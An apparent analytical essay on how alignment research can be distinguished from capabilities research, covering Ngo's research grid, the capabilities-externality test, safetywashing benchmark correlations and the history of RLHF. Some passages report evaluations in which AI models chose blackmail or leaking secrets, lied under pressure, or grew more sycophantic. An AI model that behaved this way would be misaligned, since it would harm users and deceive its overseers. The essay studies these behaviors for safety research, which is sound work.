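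He gives several examples of alignment research that has advanced capabilities or plausibly will. RLHF makes language models more obedient, but it also makes them better at carrying out a task coherently. Interpretability lets people inspect what a model is doing, and may also let them get more capable behavior out of it by adjusting its internal signals. Methods for eliciting latent knowledge, which a model has but does not report, might one day extract what AlphaFold has learned about how proteins fold. MIRI worried enough about its work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goals and decisions, to keep some of it secret.

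The effects test can therefore classify a piece of research in a way that nobody could have when it was done. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem about when an AI agent will let people switch it off, and ten years later an engineer uses the main idea of the proof to train networks faster. By this test, the mathematician was already doing capabilities research when proving the theorem.

Ngo also raises the problem that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and thinks alignment is extremely difficult, considers most existing research useless or harmful. Christiano has defended the development of RLHF and of agents built from language models. This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who uses the two labels to mean "harmful" and "beneficial", but less so for someone who only wants to know whether a method makes models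 more capable. Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree that RLHF does and still disagree about whether developing it was a mistake.

Most machine learning research is applications research, which does little for either alignment or general capabilities. A test that labels all research as either alignment or capabilities therefore misclassifies most of the field.

A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observed that most of the ways a project might help alignment haven't happened yet. An argument from future effects can therefore support any conclusion, and researchers will be drawn to the conclusion that their own work is good on balance.

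### What the work studies, and how

Research can be sorted by topic, as lists of safety topics routinely do, without knowing the researchers' intentions or predicting the effects of their work. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, files RLHF under teaching models human-aligned objectives and gives scalable oversight its own heading. But a company that uses RLHF to make its chatbot more entertaining is working on the same topic, and few people would call that safety research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) reports that a lot of the most interesting work ended up under "miscellaneous", and takes this as a sign that its categories were wrong.

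Ngo's own proposal is based on how researchers approach a topic. He suggests two features that make research valuable for preventing misalignment. One is attention to the worst case. Most machine learning research aims to improve a model's average behavior, whereas alignment researchers worry about misbehavior that may be very rare and may happen mainly when the model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this to computer security. Ideally, all software engineers would build security in from the start, but doing so takes different skills and usually doesn't happen unless some team has it as its main job.

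The other feature is a scientific approach, which tries to understand how a system works and not only to make it work. Ngo thinks this is too broad, since a better scientific understanding of training algorithms will mostly help people design better ones. So he narrows it using a distinction from psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviorists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study only what people and animals do, while cognitivists wanted to explain behavior by what goes on in the mind. Ngo thinks most machine learning researchers are behaviorists about AI. A behaviorist might count how often a model gives false answers in a thousand situations, while a cognitivist might look inside the network for its representation of what is true.

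Combining the two features gives a grid, in which Ngo places one central example of each type of research:

| | Engineering | Behaviorist science | Cognitivist science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | Scaling | Optimization science | Concept-based interpretability |
| Pessimistic case | RLHF | Scalable oversight | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Worst case | Adversarial robustness | AI control | Agent foundations |

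The pessimistic case is halfway between the average case and the worst case. Adversarial robustness means making a model behave well even on inputs designed to fool it, and AI control means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Concept-based interpretability is the search for where a network represents familiar concepts, while mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps of its computation.

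Ngo would have stopped there, but he did not expect people to give up the old terms. So he defines capabilities research as research close to the top-left corner, where scaling is, and alignment research as research close to the bottom-right corner, where agent foundations is. Everything else lies on a spectrum between them. He admits that the placements are subjective. For example, he puts robustness under engineering because the best defenses against adversarial examples are still rather hacky, even though scientists have studied such examples rigorously. After a commenter objected that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations might do harm, Ngo agreed that a project's place on the spectrum should also depend on whether the research is feasible.

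The grid is a reasonable guide to what alignment researchers should work on, at least for someone who shares Ngo's view of the problem, but a poor guide to what makes AI more capable. Agent foundations is in the alignment corner even though MIRI feared that it would advance capabilities. A study that traced exactly why a model makes mistakes in long calculations would also fall near that corner, and developers could use it to build a better model the next month. Someone who objects to speeding up AI would want to know about such effects, which the grid doesn't show.

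A reviewer of the essay, probably the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, thought Ngo was on the right track but wanted to replace the distinction between cognition and behavior. The reviewer proposed separating research that explains an underlying mechanism from research that only describes a surface pattern. Research that looks inside a system can still be superficial, for example if it reports only that performance improves when someone changes a certain parameter.

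The review distinguishes fragile from robust methods, rather than average case from worst case. A fragile method is good enough if you can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, but you need a robust method if even one failure is unacceptable. This distinction avoids the term "average", which means little until someone specifies which situations to average over. It also allows for rare failures that have a systematic cause.

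The review also contrasts precise research with vague research. Scaling laws, the formulas that predict how performance improves with more compute, are precise but don't explain the mechanism. Some of Christiano's theoretical work aims at robustness but isn't yet precise. The review also calls for theories that cover people as well as AIs, because an AI has to be aligned to somebody and people are confused about their own preferences.

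The reviewer concedes that robust, precise research into mechanisms can also help capabilities. But superficial and fragile methods are often enough to make AI more capable and unlikely to be enough to align it, so alignment researchers have more reason to avoid them. This is a better explanation than the grid of why the approach matters, but the approach still doesn't indicate what the research will lead to.

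Some people think the distinction is simpler than this. One LessWrong commenter said it is perfectly clear if "alignment" keeps what the commenter called its original, strict meaning, and refers only to methods that still work once AI is much more capable than people and their institutions. By that standard, making today's chatbots more polite is alignment research only if the method would also work on a system that could outwit an institution like the FBI.

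This makes the definition clear and excludes a lot of product work that is called alignment. It is much less useful for classifying actual projects, because nobody can yet test a method on a system that outwits the FBI, and one of the main disagreements among alignment researchers is whether RLHF would keep working on such a system. The strict definition also doesn't identify capabilities research, since a method that doesn't meet it might make AI more capable or might not work at all.

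### What customers will pay for

Customers want AI to be reliable and well behaved as well as capable, so a good deal of safety work counts as capabilities research under the commercial test. For example, a filter that stops a shop's chatbot from insulting people makes the chatbot much easier to sell but doesn't change the underlying model's abilities.

Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued about this in a LessWrong thread soon after ChatGPT came out. Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to avoid work that raises general capabilities as a side effect, and he thought research on honesty, for example, could avoid this. Christiano disagreed. He wrote that unreliability keeps companies from using AI for many purposes, and that a company like Google would struggle to release a system that confidently states falsehoods. He argued that fixing such faults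 therefore has side effects on capabilities, at least "in the sense of making ML products more valuable".

He complained that people seemed to be using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, which was too vague to support a rule about which research to avoid. Under that definition, almost any safety work that improves a real product would count as capabilities research and be held against the people who did it.

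Hendrycks answered that he did not equate general capabilities with commercial value. His list of general capabilities includes prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning, planning, data compression and sequential decision making, which most people would accept. But it also includes helpfulness, open-ended goals and internet access. Open-ended goals concern what a model tries to do rather than what it can do, and a developer can switch on internet access quickly.

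Hendrycks explained the list by defining general capabilities as those that go along with good performance on many other tasks. His example was accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph. Research on adversarial robustness made ImageNet accuracy worse, so he counted it as safety research. If robustness ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he said, many capabilities researchers would start working on it and safety researchers should find something else to do. On this view, a topic's label depends on experimental results and can change with them.

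Hendrycks thought truthfulness was too broad a goal for safety research because it combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world, calibration means expressing the right amount of confidence in them, and honesty means reporting beliefs as the system represents them internally. He regarded calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability goal, and pointed out that an AI that was extremely good at finding out the truth would be a general research tool, which people would probably use for capabilities research.

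Suppose someone asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together. If the model has learned something false about them and repeats it, it is inaccurate but honest. If it has learned that the combination is dangerous but says it is safe because the user seems to want to hear that, it is dishonest, and more medical knowledge will not fix this. If it is right seven times out of ten but always sounds certain, it is badly calibrated. A project can make the model report what it has already learned without teaching it any medicine.

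So Christiano and Hendrycks can both be right about honesty. An honest model is worth more to a hospital, even though it may not know more or reason better than a dishonest one. The division is harder to apply in an experiment, because telling these faults apart requires knowing what the model represents internally.

A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Alignment and capabilities*, shows the consequences of accepting the commercial test anyway. The original poster noted that alignment often means getting an AI to do what its user intends. People who build a chess program intend it to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned. A reply defined alignment by what the AI is trying to do, and added that if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable, then alignment research is by definition part of capabilities research, though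 a very small part. Faster chips, the software library PyTorch and the invention of the Transformer would all be capabilities progress without being alignment progress.

The first writer objected that more compute does improve alignment, because GPT-4 gave people answers closer to what they wanted than GPT-3 did, mainly because of compute. That conclusion follows if alignment means doing what the user wants, but not if it means trying to do what the user wants, since GPT-3 may have been trying just as hard.

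The reply also gives a case that makes even the small overlap doubtful. Developers might build agents that plan and invent brilliantly but lack anything like compassion, as some highly functional sociopaths do. Such agents would be very profitable as long as people could control them. Learning to give them kinder motives would matter a great deal for alignment, but customers might not pay more for it.

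### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual test compares the world with the research to the world without it. *Alignment and capabilities* describes a rule of this kind that many people who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe follow. They avoid working on any technical problem that will almost certainly get solved "by default", either because lots of people are already succeeding at it or because nobody can build powerful AI without solving it first.

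This is sensible advice about where to spend effort, but it gives odd results as a definition of capabilities research. Suppose three companies are racing to finish nearly the same chip, and the winner is a week ahead of the others. The winning team has brought more powerful AI forward by a week at most, so by this test it has done hardly any capabilities research. The same is true of the other two teams, even though the chip now exists. The test measures the difference one group makes, but many groups can together produce something large while each makes almost no difference.

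Obscure work can have the opposite problem. If only one person is studying an idea about learning, and it later makes models slightly better, all of that small gain counts against that person.

The counterfactual test also reduces the credit due to some safety work. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that companies will pay for research that stops their own chatbots from saying racist things, because they get most of the benefit, but have little reason to pay for theory that any competitor could use. If so, a volunteer who works on preventing racist output adds little to either safety or capabilities, while a theorist may add to both.

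### A model that finds errors in code

Training a language model to find mistakes in code written by other models is a realistic form of scalable oversight. Ngo cites a paper in which models trained this way identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless."

The intention test classifies research by the motives of the people doing it, so two teams might write the same program and have it classified differently. A team that fears a misaligned model will one day hide a back door in important software, and wants people to be able to find it, is doing safety research, while a team that wants its company's coding assistant to beat a rival's is doing capabilities research.

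The effects depend on how the team uses the critic's comments. If a human reviewer uses them to decide whether to install the code, the result is mainly fewer faults in the installed code, although the reviewer and the models together can also do more than before. If the comments are used in training, as a score for each attempt, the coding model learns to write better programs. That could be a large gain in capability, particularly at an AI company whose research consists mostly of code. If the team uses the comments only for review but publishes the method, other people will use it for training.

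The project's topic is scalable oversight, which is on the usual lists of safety research and in the middle square of Ngo's grid, but its method could change that classification. A critic that catches ordinary mistakes improves the average case and is close to plain engineering. A critic trained against a model that deliberately hides flaws is closer to AI control. If the team also examined the coding model's internals for signs that it had detected a flaw, the work would move toward cognitivist science.

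The critic almost certainly has commercial value, since programmers will pay for something that finds their bugs, but that alone doesn't show that it raises general capabilities. Hendrycks would ask whether the training also improves performance on other tasks, such as mathematics or planning, which the team could test.

Whether the work would have happened anyway probably depends on the kind of error. AI companies have every reason to build a critic for ordinary bugs, so a safety team that builds one speeds them up a little and adds little safety that wouldn't have come anyway. Companies have less reason to look for flaws that a model has hidden on purpose, at least until one costs them money. A safety team that works on those flaws is more likely to add safety that wouldn't have come otherwise, and it should say whether it intends to let anyone train a coding model on the results.

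## Can measurement separate safety progress from capabilities progress?

Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should routinely check their work for side effects on capabilities instead of trusting their intuitions about which topics are harmless. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), he and Mazeika proposed measuring how each safety method affects a model's general capabilities. Both also co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capabilities.

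### The side effects of a safety method

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "capabilities externality" to mean an increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They explain it with a diagram that has general capabilities on one axis and a safety metric on the other. Starting from model A, a researcher who improves only the safety metric gets model B, while one who improves both gets model C. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B, even though B and C might look equally good on the safety metric alone. Greater intelligence can make a model either safer or more dangerous, so the overall effect of C is unclear.

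They advise researchers to report how every new method affects both a safety metric and a metric that usually correlates with general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. A method improves the balance between safety and capabilities if it raises safety by more than the gain in capabilities alone would have. More cautious researchers can also check that the capability metric has hardly changed.

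Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike what the model was built to handle. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could report progress in anomaly detection just by training a better classifier. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that classifiers with 70% accuracy usually catch 60% of anomalies and classifiers with 80% accuracy catch 66%. A method that produces a classifier with 80% accuracy and a 66% catch rate just follows this trend, but one that catches 75% of anomalies while accuracy stays at 70% has improved anomaly detection without improving classification. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot real classifiers this way and conclude that such progress is possible.

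They also speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". This works better as a figure of speech than as a calculation, because measures of safety and capabilities, such as anomalies detected and photographs recognized, have no common unit. A method with no effect on capabilities would have an infinite ratio even if it barely improved safety, which is one reason the ratio can mislead people choosing between projects.

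Reporting both measurements is still good practice, but the result depends on choosing a suitable capability metric. ImageNet accuracy, for example, doesn't measure whether a method helps a model plan. Also, no test of today's model can show what other researchers will do with the method later.

### How to measure a benchmark

Even a careful researcher can mistake general capability gains for safety progress if the safety metric actually measures general ability. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They think it has several causes besides companies' public relations. Researchers who want grants have a reason to call their work safety research, and people tend to accept the label when a safety team or a famous safety researcher did the work.

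To find out which benchmarks are open to this, Ren and colleagues compared many models in four steps:

1. Put the scores in a table, called the benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark.
2. Normalize each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same average and the same spread.
3. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score.
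4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between those scores and the capabilities scores.

If *B* is the normalized matrix and *PC*<sub>1</sub> is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*<sub>1</sub>)<sub>*i*</sub>. Spearman correlation compares rankings, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. It is 100% if two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

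The table below shows five invented models. To keep the arithmetic short, it has only two capability benchmarks, mathematics and reading.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capabilities score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 50 | −1.37 | 45 | 30 |
| Birch | 30 | 40 | −1.58 | 40 | 70 |
| Cedar | 50 | 60 | 0.00 | 60 | 55 |
| Elm | 60 | 80 | 1.29 | 85 | 80 |
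| Oak | 90 | 70 | 1.65 | 80 | 50 |

Ash and Birch both average 35 points, but Ash gets the higher capabilities score. Reading scores are less spread out than mathematics scores, so after normalization Ash's 10-point lead in reading counts for more than Birch's 10-point lead in mathematics. With two benchmarks that tend to rise together, the first principal component always weights them equally, so the score is the sum of the two normalized results divided by √2. In this example, the component captures 88% of the variation among the models. With more benchmarks, those that correlate strongly with the others get more weight.

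The last step is to calculate the Spearman correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For five models, this simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/20. The ethics quiz ranks the models as the capabilities score does, except that Elm and Oak swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Σ*d*² is 20 and the correlation is zero. Ren and colleagues would conclude that a developer could raise the ethics score just by building a more capable model, but could not count on this to improve the jailbreak score.

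### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues applied this to 27 base models and 26 chat models, which had also been trained to follow instructions, using 12 capability benchmarks that included tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first principal component captured 78.3% of the variation in scores among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on most of the others. The models included Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mixtral, all now far behind the frontier, and the results below apply to chat models of that period.

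Ren and colleagues note that the capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They use this figure to judge what counts as a high correlation, and they treat anything below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
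| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Finding the answer when the text gives one | BBQ Disambiguated | 76.8% |
| Avoiding stereotypes about social groups | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
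| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, for oversight experiments | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Questions on long texts, for oversight experiments | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Calibration, by root-mean-square error | MMLU questions | 20.1%, with accuracy |
| Calibration, by Brier score | MMLU questions | 95.5%, with accuracy |
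| Questions chosen because they fooled older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Questions with misleading changes of wording | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. The high correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are easy to understand, since people prefer answers from a model that knows more. They also fit Christiano's point that making AI more aligned and making it more valuable often go together.

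The ethics results depend on whether a benchmark tests knowledge or behavior. More capable models were better at recognizing what people consider wrong, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues warn against turning this plausible distinction into a rule, because they think researchers should measure each benchmark.

Calibration is the clearest case in which the choice of scoring rule determines whether a measure tracks accuracy. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term. For answers given with confidence *c*, the second term is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of those answers that are right. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.21 for the weaker model and about 0.05 for the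 stronger one. Lower is better, so the stronger model gets a better Brier score even though it is no better calibrated. The root-mean-square calibration error leaves out the second term, which is why it hardly correlates with accuracy.

Older robustness tests mostly tracked general ability. AdvGLUE alters the wording of an ordinary language benchmark to mislead the model, but Ren and colleagues found that its scores had a 65.5% correlation with general ability, close to the 61.7% for the unaltered questions. Resistance to jailbreaks, however, didn't improve with capabilities.

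The negative correlations don't all mean the same thing. The sycophancy result is a warning that models had become more sycophantic as they became more capable. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model gets a better safety score by answering fewer of them correctly. GPQA also asks difficult science questions, but it rewards correct answers. The two benchmarks have opposite signs mainly because people want a model to know the answers to GPQA but not to WMDP. Ren and colleagues are right that nobody can pass off a general capability gain as a better WMDP score, but a developer could get an excellent score with a model that knows nothing.

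The same problem can affect tests of behavior. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 18 models on AgentHarm, which gives AI agents harmful multi-step tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, got the best safety score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so its score alone can't distinguish a model that refuses to commit fraud from one that tries and fails.

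### Does a high correlation mean capabilities research?

A benchmark can correlate strongly with capabilities across models even when a particular method raises scores on it without improving capabilities. Suppose a team trains Cedar, from the invented example, to apply the moral knowledge it already has. Its score on the ethics quiz rises from 60 to 75, while its mathematics and reading scores stay the same. This is a pure safety gain by Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. But Cedar still comes third in both rankings, so the quiz's correlation with capabilities remains 90%. Dismissing the project because of that correlation would be a mistake.

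Ren and colleagues come close to this mistake with scalable oversight. GPQA was designed to provide hard questions for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. Such an experiment has to measure how much an oversight method helps those people, whereas the 77.7% concerns how many questions a model gets right on its own. Ren and colleagues conclude that methods tested on GPQA "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement", but the figure shows only that GPQA is a capability benchmark. Their conclusion may be true of some of the methods, but one would have to test them.

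One way to separate safety progress from capabilities progress is to compare methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score may isolate calibration this way, but they don't trust researchers to keep making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. In their example, early studies of robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general ability, and later studies gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would rather have benchmarks that a more capable model doesn't automatically score higher on.

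A property that improves with capabilities may still matter for safety. A hospital needs a model to be right about which medicines are dangerous together, even if larger models tend to be better at this. Ren and colleagues' argument is about where safety researchers should spend their time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about the study, recommends working on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves, since capabilities researchers will deal with the rest. This is reasonable advice if the improvement comes soon enough and the benchmark captures the failures that matter. Ren and colleagues admit that a benchmark highly correlated with capabilities might not capture those failures. For example, a chatbot that gives better answers every year could still misbehave in a rare situation that Chatbot Arena users never try.

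Successful safety work can also produce a high correlation. A commenter on the post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may therefore have had more safety training. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from all their new models, WMDP's correlation with capabilities could become positive. A co-author who posts as adamk agreed that the correlations don't show causes. The team would like researchers to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, which would also make the safety benchmarks look like capability benchmarks.

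A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as the paper acknowledges. Random numbers would have a correlation of about zero. Wang and colleagues give a more realistic example with R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The official score rewards catching unsafe records and penalizes false alarms. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested did. This score has a 76% correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Counting only the harmless records a model correctly passes lowers the correlation to 16%. Under a 40% cutoff, this change in scoring is enough to reclassify R-Judge from a capability test to something distinct, even though the models' answers are the same. But the second scoring rule would give full marks to a program that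 always answered "safe".

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why the study concentrated on correlation when the size of the improvement also matters. If every model scores between 50 and 51 points, the scores may correlate perfectly with capabilities, but no developer can advertise the difference as a breakthrough. The study had included this point in a diagram, and adamk agreed that it should have explained it better.

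The choice of models can also change the result. In the invented example, the correlation for refusing jailbreaks is zero with all five models, −40% without Elm and +40% without Birch. Shash42 noted that someone could deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by adding models with extra safety training. Even with the 26 models in the actual study, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval around Discrim-Eval's 33% at roughly −6% to 64%, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because many of the models are related. The study therefore can't establish with confidence whether Discrim-Eval falls above or below the 40% cutoff, but it is much more informative about ETHICS and WMDP.

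Wang and colleagues found in their own work that small samples can mislead. R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The strong general factor has persisted. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for frontier models, finds that the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores, close to the 2024 figure for base models. This suggests that a single capabilities score is still a fair summary, though the study has no bearing on safety benchmarks.

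Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest later test of safety benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 that gave usable results. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlations with capability benchmarks were negative. The results held when they separately analyzed models released before and after October 2024.

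They also examined BBQ, the bias benchmark. One of its questions is, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. They found that accuracy on BBQ was more like a reasoning score than like other measures of bias. This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies reported with a new commercial model.

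Their analysis also suggests a possible flaw in the 2024 method. Benchmarks judged by another language model resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. A multiple-choice test of refusing harmful requests grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with refusal tests in which models write their own answers. Many capability benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a safety benchmark may correlate with them partly because it has the same format. Ren and colleagues didn't separate this effect from real dependence on capabilities.

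Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure safety separately from capabilities. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) describes a test that measures honesty apart from accuracy, much as Hendrycks had urged. The researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. They count a response as a lie only if it contradicts the model's earlier answers. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated positively with training compute (87.3%), while honesty correlated negatively (−59.9%). The researchers also tested two ways to make a given model more honest. Telling Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its honesty score by 12.2 points, and adjusting its internal representations raised it by 6.6. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test would also require comparing general benchmark scores before and after each change.

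The negative trend for honesty may not have lasted. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran MASK on 12 newer models for a different purpose, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both scored high. Two models don't establish a new trend, but they are a reason not to treat the 2025 figure as a general rule.

The evidence on AI agents is mixed. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, several research groups have reported early signs that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, more capable models generally acted more safely, but the figures exclude tasks the agents failed to carry out.

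Wang and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores on knowledge tests tended to avoid these actions less often (a correlation of −44%). When the group was enlarged to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −16%, though the difference could be due to chance. Even in the original group, knowledge scores poorly predicted how individual models behaved. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini, which scored much higher on the knowledge tests, did so in 1%.

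When Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, the correlations between capability and safety were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged near zero. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half in how well they resisted jailbreaks. The comparison included only a few models from each developer and can't identify what the safer developers did differently. Still, such differences would be hard to explain if safety scores measured only capability.

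## Has safety research advanced AI capabilities?

RLHF, which uses people's ratings to guide a model's training, is an example of a safety method that a company used to build a product. Alignment researchers developed it in the late 2010s, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. People who agree about most of these events still disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success and whether someone else would soon have done the same work.

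### How the method works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, into InstructGPT. When the team asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments and InstructGPT wrote the story.

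The training had three steps:

1. Demonstrations: contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. Comparisons: the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
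3. Reinforcement learning: the model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

The reward model learns by predicting the contractors' choices. If it scores answer A at *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B at *r*<sub>B</sub>, it predicts that a contractor will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible.

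The scores only approximate the contractors' opinions, so a model trained too hard to maximize them may produce answers that score well but read badly. To limit this, the third step subtracts a penalty from each score, β log(*p*<sub>new</sub>/*p*<sub>old</sub>), where *p*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the model now gives the answer, *p*<sub>old</sub> is the probability after the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β points.

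A developer could also stop after the first step and sell a model that only imitates good answers. Much of the later debate is about how much worse that model would have been.

### Why alignment researchers developed it

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano explains why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by their expected consequences, and to train it to take actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do serious harm. He had ideas for fixing these problems, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that even the simple version would need an impractical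 amount of human judgment. He hoped that building the simple version would get people to work on the fixes.

The first project trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Christiano had considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that human feedback would be more compelling. An early attempt with LSTM language models didn't look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, then built a larger team, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready to use in products. Some team members then started that work, which became InstructGPT.

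Alignment researchers both published the idea and helped turn it into a product. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a project of OpenAI's alignment team, and Christiano is a co-author of their paper. They thought using real customers' prompts benefited alignment research because it showed which techniques worked outside the laboratory.

### What InstructGPT showed

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective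 than training larger models, a conclusion that a company interested only in sales could also have reached.

The basic version of RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training recovered most of the loss, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. These results show little or no gain in general capabilities as Hendrycks defines them, although the gain was large when measured by commercial value.

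The safety results were mixed too. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but far more when asked to be toxic. It was no less biased, and it usually followed harmful instructions. Making a model better at following instructions makes it more useful to all its users, including those with bad intentions.

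Ngo later quoted the comparison between the small and large models in the argument over ChatGPT. *What just happened* uses it against Christiano's view that supervised training would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. Ngo adds in brackets that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had undergone supervised fine-tuning, and cites the first figure in the InstructGPT paper. This is wrong, because the GPT-3 that lost to the small InstructGPT had no supervised fine-tuning. The figure shows how often contractors preferred each model to a supervised 175-billion-parameter model, which was used as the baseline. The small InstructGPT had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its win can't show how much each contributed.

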